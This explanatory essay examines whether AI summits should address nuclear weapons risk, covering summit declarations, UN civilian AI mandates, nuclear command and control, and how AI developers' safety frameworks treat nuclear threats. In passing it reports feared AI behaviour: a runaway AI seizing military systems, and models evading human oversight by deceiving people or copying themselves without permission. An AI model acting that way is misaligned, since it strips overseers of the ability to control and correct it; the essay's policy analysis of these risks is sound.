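# Should AI safety summits take up nuclear weapons risk?

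## What are AI safety summits, and what does nuclear risk mean here?

At AI safety summits, governments discuss the risks and uses of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) with the companies that build it and some outside researchers. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, followed by South Korea in Seoul in 2024, France in Paris in February 2025 and India in New Delhi in February 2026. Switzerland will host the fifth in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Only the first had the word "safety" in its official title, so "AI summits" is the better name for the series. The Week's *88 countries, organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes how the early meetings gave much of their attention to the dangers of the most capable models, and how India then turned towards development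 and economic growth.

Politicians who want others to take AI seriously often compare it with nuclear weapons. A week before the Bletchley summit, Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, quoted a statement in which hundreds of AI experts listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war (*Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023). The National (2023) reported that he repeated the comparison at the summit. In June 2026 the director of the CIA, John Ratcliffe, described the capabilities of the leading models as "akin to digital nuclear weapons" (*Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, 2026). A week later Yvette Cooper, then Britain's foreign secretary, argued in her essay *Britain’s place in the new world order* (2026) that governments should not wait for an "AI equivalent of Hiroshima" before they agree on rules. The Next Web used the comparison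 in its headline, *UK’s Cooper warns of an AI ‘Hiroshima’ and calls for global rules*.

Yet governments have said little about nuclear weapons at the summits. At Bletchley they singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology as special concerns, and the word "nuclear" does not appear in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

This is less odd than it sounds, because the comparisons are about scale. In a commentary for RUSI, a defence think tank in London, a former British defence secretary called AI that surpasses people in every field a threat "analogous in scale" to nuclear war. None of the speakers claimed in these remarks that AI makes nuclear war more likely. Some critics reject the comparison even as a measure of scale. *Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, argues that the sudden destruction of a nuclear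 attack is a poor model for the harms of AI, and that equating the two encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that once drove the arms race. Neither view is enough to decide whether an AI summit should discuss nuclear weapons. That depends on what a summit can do and, to a large extent, on which nuclear risk is meant.

### What a summit covers and what it can produce

The UK government set a narrow scope for the first summit in its introduction for participants, *AI Safety Summit* (2023). The organisers focused on two dangers from frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. One was misuse, such as using a model to help with a biological attack or a cyberattack. The other was loss of control, in which an advanced system acts against its builders' intentions. The organisers left bias, misinformation and job losses largely to other bodies,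 and kept the guest list to around 100 people.

Delegates then discussed misuse, unexpected capabilities, "rogue" AI and the spread of AI through society. In *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, written for the Washington think tank CSIS, Michael Frank noted that discussion of cyberattacks seemed limited to criminals and other non-state groups, although officials in Washington were very worried about China. Frank thought a dispute between rivals would have conflicted with Britain's effort to include China. Nuclear weapons are an even more sensitive subject between the same governments.

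A summit can produce four kinds of result. The best known is a declaration, a text that governments endorse together. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, endorsed one at Bletchley, as did the European Union. Because each government must be willing to endorse the text, a declaration tends to contain only what none of them objects to.

A chair's summary is easier to write because the host issues it on its own authority as an account of the meeting. Britain did this with *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). It also published notes on the individual discussions, *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), with a reminder that they were not British policy. A host can therefore record that a subject came up even if the participants could not have agreed on a sentence about it.

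Companies can make pledges too, alone or alongside governments. On the second day at Bletchley, leaders of ten governments and the EU met executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and other developers. In a joint statement published by the UK government (2023), they supported working together to test new models for risks to national security, safety and society. Signatories can differ even between documents from the same summit. China had joined the declaration the day before but was not part of this statement.

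Finally, a summit can commission research. Sunak had proposed an international expert panel modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments. The governments at Bletchley mandated a series of scientific reports. The second full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), drew on more than 100 experts. Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the EU and the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) each nominated an adviser, but the experts had full discretion over the content. The report makes no specific policy recommendations, as lawyers at Inside Privacy noted in *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

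None of this is binding, so a government that ignores a summit declaration breaks no treaty. Participants at the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi were careful to describe one initiative after another as "voluntary". Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in the summit's declaration. Still, voluntary decisions can have lasting effects. The scientific report, for example, has outlasted the government that proposed it.

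### Where else governments talk about AI

*Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, by Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, reports that many international bodies had AI on their agendas in 2025. The bodies relevant here fall into three groups.

The AI summits belong with the UN's talks on civilian AI. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a 40-member scientific panel writes an annual report and governments meet each year for a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Assembly limited both to the "non-military domain", but the summits have no such written limit.

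Military AI has its own forums. At the UN, these include the General Assembly's First Committee, which covers disarmament and international security, and the Disarmament Commission. Outside the UN, the Netherlands started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which has met in The Hague, Seoul and A Coruña and will meet in Nairobi in April 2027. Attendance is patchy. Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* explains that the REAIM organisers did not invite Russia, and that the United States stayed away from UN exchanges on military AI in June 2026.

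Lastly, the nuclear-armed states talk among themselves. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden of the United States and Xi Jinping of China affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, known as the P5, also sponsor a dialogue on reducing nuclear risk, but as of early 2025 it did not cover AI, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025).

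### Nuclear command, control and communications

Much of the debate concerns nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, sensors, computers and links through which a state detects an attack, decides on nuclear use and sends orders. The American system serves more than 3,700 weapons and consists of over 250 separate programmes, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025). That document came out of a workshop funded by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. The people who run the system follow a rule they call "always/never", which means the weapons must always be usable when the president orders it and never usable otherwise.

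NC3 has three main jobs.

1. Warning. Sensors pick up signs of an attack, and staff judge whether it is real and how serious it is.
2. Decision. Political and military leaders confer and choose what to do. Planners draw up options long beforehand, because in a crisis there may be very little time.
3. Transmission of orders. The decision has to reach the forces that carry it out, in a form they can recognise as genuine. The same links carry the order to stop.

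Around these sits a great deal of routine work, such as maintaining the weapons and training crews.

The United States already uses AI in its warning systems, where fairly old-fashioned, rule-based software combines data from several command centres. AI could also help verify messages or summarise a crisis for the people who brief the president. It is unclear from public reporting whether any country has put generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, into NC3. Experts at the workshop worried little about AI in maintenance and much more about AI that supports decisions, where a mistake would be hardest to catch in time. Much American equipment is too old to run modern AI, and the Federation of American Scientists sees this as a chance to settle the rules before the equipment is replaced.

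A ban on machines launching nuclear weapons would therefore not cover most of these uses. The Future of Life Institute points out that a leader who keeps the final decision may still base it on a briefing that AI helped to prepare.

### Four meanings of nuclear risk

People who say that an AI summit should, or should not, deal with "nuclear risk" may be talking about quite different things.

*Nuclear misuse* of AI models means using a model to help acquire or build a nuclear weapon. For example, a group that has stolen highly enriched uranium might ask a chatbot how to turn it into a working bomb. This is the closest of the four to the summits' original purpose, since the organisers at Bletchley wanted to prevent non-state groups from misusing models and included the "development of dangerous technologies" among their examples. But when Sunak listed the weapons that AI might make easier to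 build, he named only chemical and biological ones.

*AI inside NC3* covers any use of AI in the three jobs above. For example, an AI warning system might misclassify harmless signals as incoming missiles, and officers with only minutes to decide might believe the warning. This danger comes from a state's own equipment and doesn't require a terrorist or hacker.

*AI outside NC3* can unsettle deterrence without being used in any country's command system. Deterrence works only if a country can hit back after being attacked, and China relies partly on mobile land-based missile launchers to do this. If the United States could find them all by using AI to search satellite images, China might fear a first strike and build more missiles or plan to fire them sooner. China might react this way even if its leaders only believed the United States could do this. The Future of Life Institute considers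 the other P5 states less exposed because they depend more on submarines, though better ways of tracking submarines would raise the same worry. This category also includes AI-assisted cyberattacks on military networks and the fear that a rival's lead in AI will soon make one's own arsenal useless.

*Nuclear war whether or not AI is involved* is the oldest and broadest of these concerns. New START, the treaty that capped American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, the Arms Control Association, which lobbies for such treaties, faults the Trump administration for failing to engage constructively with Russia or China on what comes next. In *AI must be developed and governed in the interests of humanity*, a speaker for the Elders, a group of former statesmen and stateswomen, described how arsenals are growing again after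 decades of decline. A conventional war between nuclear-armed states could also turn nuclear without AI being involved. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that nuclear use will always depend on politics and war, so the focus on AI in the launch decision is largely misplaced.

These meanings overlap somewhat. For instance, an AI-assisted cyberattack on a warning network starts outside NC3 but does its damage inside it. The distinctions still matter because different people would have to act in each case. AI companies, which attend the summits, decide how much help their models give someone trying to build a nuclear bomb. Armed forces decide what software goes into a warning centre, and they disclose little about it. Limits on warheads are up to the governments that own them. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including Russia, endorsed the New Delhi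 declaration, but Pakistan and North Korea did not. Whether the summits should take up nuclear risk may therefore depend on which meaning is intended.

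## What have AI summits and the UN's civilian AI talks said about nuclear weapons?

Governments have adopted declarations at all four AI summits so far, and none of them contains the word "nuclear". The ministers at Seoul in 2024 came closest. They warned that AI models might help terrorists and other non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, and in the same paragraph cited a UN resolution that also covers nuclear weapons. Military AI has come up more often, but usually in a side document or as a matter for another forum.

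The summits have left nuclear weapons out, but unlike the UN's civilian AI talks, they have no written limit that excludes the subject. A host who wanted to raise nuclear risk would therefore face a different obstacle at a summit than at the UN.

### Bletchley Park, 2023

Published before the first summit, the UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* defined AI safety broadly, as preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether deliberate or accidental, and whether they affect one person or the whole world. That definition would include a nuclear war caused by faulty warning software. But the document narrowed the summit's agenda to misuse and loss of control, and its account of misuse focused on "non-state actors", which covers a terrorist using a chatbot but not an air force using an AI warning system.

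The officials left out bias, misinformation and job losses because they did not want to duplicate the work of other international bodies. They never mentioned military AI, though they could have given the same reason for leaving it out, since the first REAIM summit on military AI had taken place that February. The technology itself was not outside the scope, because Britain included some "narrow" AI, meaning systems built for a specific task, where these could be dangerous. The software in a warning centre is closer to narrow AI than to a chatbot.

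Delegates also received a long background paper, the UK government's *Frontier AI*. Its section on misuse covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation. *Frontier AI* acknowledges that these are only a few of the important misuse risks and says it does not mean to play down the others.

The same paper mentioned military systems in its discussion of loss of control. It argued that a runaway AI would need some control over systems with large effects, "such as military or financial systems", to cause a catastrophe. It also described a slower route, in which economic and geopolitical pressure leads organisations to hand over one important decision after another to AI, and people come to rely on it too much. One cause it listed was automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. This is very close to the usual worry about AI in NC3,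 but the paper did not apply it to nuclear weapons.

The governments' declaration was much shorter and vaguer. The governments introduced their two special concerns, cybersecurity and biotechnology, with the words "such as", which leaves the list open. They also warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional. They did not mention weapons or armed forces. The list of participants that the UK government published with the declaration includes five countries that have nuclear weapons (the United States, China, Britain, France and India) and Israel, which is believed to have them.

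Michael Frank's debrief for CSIS suggests one reason for naming biology and not nuclear weapons. Frank expected governments to agree fairly easily on biological safeguards because, he wrote, every country at Bletchley belonged to the convention that bans biological weapons, though Israel does not. A government that has renounced a weapon can condemn it without embarrassment over its own forces, but six of the governments at Bletchley could not do that with nuclear weapons.

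This may explain why nobody wanted to discuss arsenals or NC3. It does not explain the silence on nuclear misuse well, since all six would presumably like to stop a terrorist from building a bomb. The more likely reason for that silence is that people in 2023 worried more about biology. Participants in the roundtable on misuse concluded that the latest models made it "slightly easier" for unsophisticated attackers to carry out cyberattacks or design biological or chemical weapons. The published account did not mention nuclear weapons.

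Two passages in the British summaries come closer to the subject. The first is from the roundtable on loss of control, chaired by Singapore's communications minister, Josephine Teo. According to the UK government's notes, "There are decisions that should not be handed to an AI system", and society should work out how to avoid relying on AI too much. Launching a nuclear weapon is an obvious candidate, but the notes give no examples. CSIS later wrote that the delegates had "resolved to define" a set of such decisions. That is stronger than the notes, which read more like a suggestion for future work. No later summit declaration contains such a list.

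The other passage, in the chair's summary, comes after a paragraph on disinformation, crime and bias. The UK government recorded there that "one further risk noted was the use of AI for military purposes". It added that this had not been the main subject on either day, and that Britain and other nations welcomed the REAIM summit. So participants at Bletchley did raise military AI, and the host pointed to another forum. Participants also discussed whether AI in critical infrastructure should have an infallible off-switch. That question would have been worth asking about early-warning networks too.

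### Seoul, 2024

At the second summit, leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the main document, available from the Australian government as *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). They gave innovation and inclusivity equal standing with safety, and they did not mention weapons or armed forces. They acknowledged a UN General Assembly resolution from earlier that year on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, which the Assembly had restricted to the non-military domain. The leaders were therefore endorsing a civilian framework, although they did not describe their own declaration as civilian.

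Ministers from 27 countries and the EU went into more detail the next day. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), they tried to describe what would make a model's risks "severe". One test was whether the model could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. Another was whether the model could evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

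The ministers then listed the international law that states should follow, including the conventions on chemical and biological weapons and UN Security Council Resolution 1540. Their paragraph doesn't mention nuclear weapons, but Resolution 1540, passed in 2004 to keep weapons of mass destruction out of terrorists' hands, covers them on the same footing as chemical and biological weapons.

The ministers did not explain why they left out the word "nuclear". I suspect the drafters carried on from Bletchley, where everyone had talked about biology and chemistry. India and Israel, which both endorsed the statement, have never joined the NPT, but that probably isn't the reason, because the ministers could have added the word without citing the treaty. They also cited the biological weapons convention, although Israel is outside that too, and avoided any difficulty by asking each state to act "in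 accordance with" its own obligations.

 

The statement does not explicitly exclude defence, but a government that wanted to keep its military systems out of the discussion could cite another phrase in it. The ministers recognised their role in managing the risks of frontier models that are "commercially or publicly available", which does not describe a tool that a contractor builds for a classified warning network.

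China had endorsed the Bletchley text but did not endorse this one. MLex (2024), a regulatory news service, reported that Chinese officials attended the ministerial session without joining the agreements. The summits' most specific language on weapons of mass destruction therefore lacks the support of China, a nuclear-armed state with some of the world's leading AI companies.

One of those companies, Zhipu, did join fifteen other developers in signing the industry pledges that Britain and South Korea announced in Seoul. In the text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to set thresholds beyond which a model's severe risks would be "intolerable", and not to develop or deploy a model that could not stay below them. The pledges don't name any type of weapon. Each company chooses its own thresholds, with advice from its home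 government "as appropriate", so it can decide whether to count help with a nuclear weapon as an intolerable risk.

The ministers hoped to have proposals on such thresholds ready for the next summit, which would have been a good time to decide whether nuclear misuse belonged on the list.

### Paris, 2025

Governments and companies had agreed to use the Paris summit to define red lines for AI, according to the Nigerian broadcaster TVC News. France instead renamed the event the AI Action Summit and gave it a much broader, more commercial agenda. According to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, discussions of risk were "not so much deprioritised as excised". Organisations that wanted to present work on security threats or company safety frameworks hastily arranged sessions in hotels around the city. TVC News also reported that Anthropic called the result a "missed opportunity".

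The AI Action Summit's main document was a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. Sixty states signed it, including China and India but not the United States, according to *Looking back at the AI Action Summit with Sofia Romansky*, from the Dutch security think tank HCSS. The statement focuses on access to AI, jobs, energy use and the danger that a few firms will dominate the market. It does not mention nuclear weapons or any others. The only hint that AI has military uses is a call to respect international law "including humanitarian law" (the law of armed conflict). That call appears in a long list with gender equality, consumer protection and intellectual property.

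Britain refused to sign. A spokesperson for Keir Starmer, then prime minister, complained that the text did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security", according to TVC News. The spokesperson did not mention nuclear weapons, and Britain had left them out of its own summit's declaration, so the complaint is weak evidence that Britain wanted to discuss them. It does show a nuclear-armed state criticising a summit text for having too little on security.

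Military AI featured in Paris that week, though not in the summit's main statement. Sofia Romansky of HCSS spoke on a summit panel about it. Euronews (2025) reported that Helsing, a German defence company, had partnered with the French AI developer Mistral to build systems for European defence, and described the summit as a catalyst for military cooperation in the EU.

Some governments also endorsed a separate "Paris Declaration on maintaining human control in AI enabled weapon systems". The European Union's *EU Statement on Responsible Military Use of New and Emerging Technologies* (2025) says 27 countries endorsed it and describes it as a set of principles for responsible military use that recalls the law of armed conflict. French opposition deputies later proposed an amendment at the Assemblée nationale to cite the declaration in a parliamentary text. Their amendment refers to France and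 about thirty other countries.

The separate declaration shows that a summit host can address military AI without including it in the main statement. Governments could sign either document without the other. The drawback is that the separate declaration gets fewer supporters. Its usefulness for nuclear risk is also doubtful, because a principle about human control of a weapon system doesn't obviously apply to software that sorts warning data or prepares briefings.

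### New Delhi, 2026

India's declaration attracted far more support and contains even less about danger. *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026) includes the full text. Most of the declaration's seven "chakras", or pillars, are about spreading AI more widely, with topics such as affordable computing, skills, scientific research and economic growth. Unlike the Seoul statement, it does not mention chemical or biological weapons. In the pillar on secure and trusted AI, the participants noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important", and then turned to voluntary measures led by industry.

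Negotiators probably did not remove a stronger sentence late in the negotiations. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft from nine days before the summit, is almost identical to the final version and also has no wording on weapons or military use. That draft had already been revised, so an earlier one may have been different.

Seven nuclear-armed states support the New Delhi text, more than supported any earlier summit declaration. Their presence may not be why it leaves out weapons. India had set out to hold a summit about development, and many of the 88 countries and organisations that endorsed the text would benefit more from cheap computing power than from a paragraph on catastrophic risk.

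### The Paris Call and the Geneva summit

In November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron of France returned to AI safety, bringing together around 50 participants, in Paris and online, including heads of government, researchers and the leaders of major AI companies. Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026) reports that they supported independent public assessments of advanced models, faster alerts about serious incidents, and accountability for developers.

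The resulting text is the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The version on the Dutch government's website is titled *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), but it is unrelated to the 2025 "Paris Declaration" on weapons. The signatories describe the risks of frontier models as "inherently global" and accept that no state, company or international organisation can manage all of them alone.

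Six countries and ten companies signed Macron's Paris Call. The companies, which included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, promised shutdown mechanisms, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The United States and China did not sign. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the text lacked enforcement power.

None of Macron's three priorities is about weapons or armed forces, but the incident alerts could still help limit nuclear misuse. If a developer discovered that someone had used its model to work on a bomb design, an alert could quickly warn other developers, whose models the same person might try next. It is unclear whether companies would treat such a case as a serious incident, and Google and Meta are not among the signatories, which leaves a large gap in any warning system.

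The Paris Call is not part of the summit series, which continues in Geneva in June 2027. Participants have not yet adopted a declaration there, so the question of nuclear risk is still open. The Conference on Disarmament, the main standing forum for arms-control negotiations, also meets in Geneva, and many countries keep disarmament diplomats in the city. Switzerland could easily find experts to invite, but governments that dislike the idea could easily argue that nuclear weapons already have their own forum.

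### The UN's civilian talks and European law

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, which restricts the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue to non-military matters. Governments held the first Dialogue in July 2026 under that restriction.

This clearly keeps AI in NC3 out of the panel's reports. It also seems to exclude most other ways AI could unsettle deterrence, such as by helping armed forces find an enemy's missile launchers. Nuclear misuse is less clear, but the panel could probably study it within its mandate, because a terrorist who asks a chatbot for help with a nuclear bomb is not making military use of AI in the ordinary sense. It is rather odd that the panel can probably study whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, but not whether a model could mislead a government with thousands of them.

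The EU's AI Act similarly does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes (Finabel, 2026), and the Council of Europe's AI convention also leaves out national defence. But the AI Act's preamble names chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks among the dangers of general-purpose models, which shows that a law can exempt military uses of AI and still mention nuclear misuse.

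The table compares the texts.

| Forum and text | Date | Nuclear misuse | NC3 | Military use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | Nov 2023 | No; cybersecurity and biotechnology named | No | No |
| Bletchley summaries | Nov 2023 | No; biological and chemical weapons named | No; some unnamed decisions should stay with people | Noted as a risk, with a pointer to REAIM |
| Seoul Declaration | May 2024 | No | No | No |
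| Seoul ministerial statement | May 2024 | Only through Resolution 1540 | No | No; covers models on the market or open to the public |
| Seoul company pledges | May 2024 | No weapon named | No | No |
| Paris statement | Feb 2025 | No | No | Only a reference to humanitarian law |
| Paris declaration on weapon systems | Feb 2025 | Outside its subject | Not singled out in the EU's description | Yes, its whole subject |
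| New Delhi Declaration | Feb 2026 | No | No | No |
| Paris Call | Nov 2026 | Not among Macron's priorities | Not among Macron's priorities | Not among Macron's priorities |
| UN panel and Dialogue | Aug 2025 | Probably allowed | Excluded | Excluded |
| EU AI Act | 2024 | Named in the preamble | Excluded | Excluded |

### How hosts changed the agenda

A summit's host strongly influences what is discussed, because it picks the title, invites the guests and circulates the draft declaration. Britain published five objectives for its summit in early September 2023, about two months before the meeting. Three dealt with frontier AI, and only the last was about using AI for good. France and India each gave their own summit a different purpose.

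Money was part of the reason. During the Paris summit, Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI, and the president of the European Commission announced a €200 billion fund, according to RUSI. A government that wants to attract AI investors has little reason to devote a two-day summit to how AI might kill people.

But Britain's agenda also had critics with no commercial interest. Many campaigners thought its narrow focus on future catastrophes suited large AI companies and distracted from harm that people were already suffering. CSIS reported that most of the civil society groups that came for the summit were not on the guest list and met at the British Library instead. Kamala Harris, then the American vice-president, raised the campaigners' concern about present harm in a speech on the opening day, asking whether it isn't existential for an old man to lose his health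 cover because of a faulty algorithm. Developing countries objected that they would feel the effects of AI without having the computers or data to build it.

A commentary from eTrade for all, a partnership that promotes online trade in developing countries, described the Paris statement's attention to jobs, consumers and market concentration as a welcome "rebalancing". But this rebalancing also removed the list of severe risks, where nuclear misuse could most easily have been added.

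On the other hand, the summit agenda has proved easy to change. Macron presided over the summit that moved safety discussions out to hotels, but less than two years later he was asking governments and companies to sign a call with "safety" in its title. Switzerland, as the next host, does not have to follow India's programme.

### Silence and deliberate exclusion

It is harder to say how much of the summits' silence was intentional. Leaving out NC3 looks like a choice, at least at the beginning. Britain defined the scope carefully, wanted China to attend, and referred participants who mentioned military AI to REAIM. The Seoul wording about commercial and public models is consistent with that choice. This doesn't prove that anyone proposed nuclear command as a topic and was turned down, and the published texts contain no sign of such a proposal.

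The omission of nuclear misuse looks more like an oversight. Nuclear misuse fits the British definition of misuse and involves the non-state groups that the organisers wanted to discuss, and the ministers in Seoul cited the relevant Security Council resolution. Nuclear-armed states could endorse a sentence about it without revealing or giving up anything.

To bring NC3 into the UN's civilian talks, governments would have to persuade the General Assembly to change the mandate it adopted in 2025. A summit host could simply add NC3 to the programme. A government that objected could cite the practice of the past four summits but no rule, though it could still decline to sign the final statement.

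## How do AI developers guard against models helping to build nuclear weapons?

No summit declaration has mentioned the risk that AI models could help someone build a nuclear weapon, but some companies that attend the summits already work on it. OpenAI included nuclear threats in the trial version of its safety framework in 2023. Since 2024, American nuclear weapons officials have tested Anthropic's models for this risk. So one kind of nuclear risk is already part of frontier AI safety. However, developers give it less attention than biological weapons, and two of the three leading American companies give nuclear weapons less attention than they once did.

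### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a company's own set of rules for deciding when a model has become dangerous and what to do about it. METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve developers that had published a framework. The companies that signed the Seoul pledges had promised to write something similar.

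A framework starts with a named danger, such as a small group making a biological weapon. The developer then sets a capability threshold, which is an ability that would make this danger much worse. It tests new models to see whether they have that ability or are close to it. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer applies stronger safeguards or holds the model back.

For example, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training (such as an undergraduate science degree) to make or obtain, and then use, chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. The safeguards for these models include classifiers (separate AI systems that check conversations for dangerous content), vetting for users who need an exemption, and security against theft of the model.

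It can be hard to tell whether a model has reached a threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic turned on stronger protections for a new model before determining that they were necessary. Other cases are clearer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, announced that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's framework then required stronger safeguards.

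In both cases the company set the threshold, ran or commissioned the tests and judged the results. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises Google for relying on internal judgment with little external accountability. Anthropic has also become more cautious in its promises. Its policy now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone.

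### Nuclear weapons in the current frameworks

Developers often group chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as CBRN. The table shows how Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* treat the nuclear part.

| Developer | Earlier version | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CBRN thresholds for help to individuals and to state programmes (2025) | Thresholds for chemical and biological weapons only |
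| OpenAI | CBRN among the dangers it tracked (2023) | Tracks biological and chemical weapons; lists nuclear and radiological ones for research |
| Google DeepMind | Biological weapons only (2024) | One heading for all four |

Anthropic removed the nuclear part of its policy in a February 2026 rewrite, and the term "CBRN" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) now appears only in the policy's list of past changes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from the same month, assesses four dangers, none of them nuclear: known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, sabotage by AI models, and automated research.

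The rewrite also removed a threshold that Anthropic had added less than a year earlier, for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of "moderately resourced" states. The removal matters more for nuclear weapons than for the other weapons, because only states have built nuclear weapons. A government with some money, some physicists and a secret programme is more likely than a terrorist group to seek a chatbot's help with building one.

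One of Anthropic's remaining thresholds could cover nuclear weapons indirectly. It concerns models that can automate the work of top research teams in fields where fast progress might upset the balance of power, and Anthropic lists "weapons development" as one example. But for now Anthropic tests only whether models can automate AI research.

OpenAI has been more explicit about the demotion. In April 2025 it moved nuclear and radiological dangers into a list of research categories, which could cause severe harm but do not yet meet its criteria for tracking. To be tracked, a risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people can already do, and either sudden or impossible to undo. A nuclear explosion is clearly severe and impossible to undo, so OpenAI presumably doubts that a model makes one much more likely, or that anyone outside government can measure the effect.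 The company said it was still working on tests for these categories. Their status may soon change, since Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework that sets them.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, has widened its safety framework from biological weapons alone to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The current version, from April 2026, groups all four under one heading, so nuclear weapons have the same formal status as biological ones but no threshold of their own.

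A California law has led the other two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, to cover nuclear weapons again. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk. According to a bill analysis from the California State Assembly, this includes the risk of a model giving "expert-level assistance" with a nuclear weapon, if it could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people in one incident or to over $1 billion in damage. Anthropic responded with a separate compliance framework that covers nuclear threats, and kept its older policy as a voluntary one. OpenAI's compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach. Both companies' own policies give nuclear weapons less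 weight than the compliance documents do, or none.

### Why biology gets more attention

Information is not usually considered the main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which a chatbot can't supply. Both are scarce and very expensive to produce, and governments guard them closely. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon may be able to buy much of what they need, so expert advice could make more of a difference.

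This reasoning fits the criteria that Anthropic uses to choose its priorities. In the Risk Report, these include whether AI clearly adds to the danger from other technologies and whether past attacks suggest that the scenario is realistic. Anthropic does not apply these two criteria to nuclear terrorism there, but nuclear terrorism would probably do badly on both, because no terrorist group has ever set off a nuclear bomb and better advice would not remove the hardest step.

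There is a little experimental support for this view. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares how well non-experts can plan an attack with a model's help and with public tools alone. It found few confirmed increases in risk, and those were mainly radiological. This is roughly what one would expect if material is the obstacle, because the radioactive sources used in hospitals and factories are much easier to obtain than bomb material. But the study did not test whether anyone could carry out the plans.

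Secrecy is the other obstacle, because testers cannot judge a model's answer without knowing the right one, and officials who know it cannot publish it. When OpenAI tested its o1 model in 2024, it used no classified information and warned that this limited its ability to assess some steps in making a weapon. It concluded from what it could test that o1, with its safeguards, could not meaningfully help, and added that a comprehensive evaluation would need the US Department of Energy.

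The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP, 2025) agrees that the need for expertise and secret information may have discouraged AI developers from working on nuclear risk. But it argues that they can make significant progress without discussing weapon design, by concentrating on the security of nuclear material. If the scarcity of that material is the main obstacle to building a weapon, the main concern is a model that helps someone steal it.

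The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, warns in *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) that new AI abilities may help attackers overcome physical, technical or logistical barriers to acquiring nuclear material or sabotaging a facility. A model that can break into a plant's computers might then be more dangerous than one that knows a lot of physics. In that case, a developer's cybersecurity threshold may do more to prevent nuclear terrorism than a nuclear threshold would, although neither Anthropic nor OpenAI designed its cybersecurity threshold for that purpose.

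AI developers cannot manage this risk alone, because they do not guard nuclear material. VCDNP's summary of its consultations with AI and nuclear security professionals concludes that the work will fall disproportionately on the people responsible for nuclear security. It recommends regular channels of communication between them and AI developers. An AI summit would be a reasonable place to set these up.

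The Frontier Model Forum is also trying to develop shared tests and safeguards through its *AI-Nuclear Workstream*. It releases material only after expert review, because a publication about AI and nuclear threats could inform attackers or draw their attention to the idea. Developers may therefore be doing more than the public can see, and outsiders have to take much of their work on trust.

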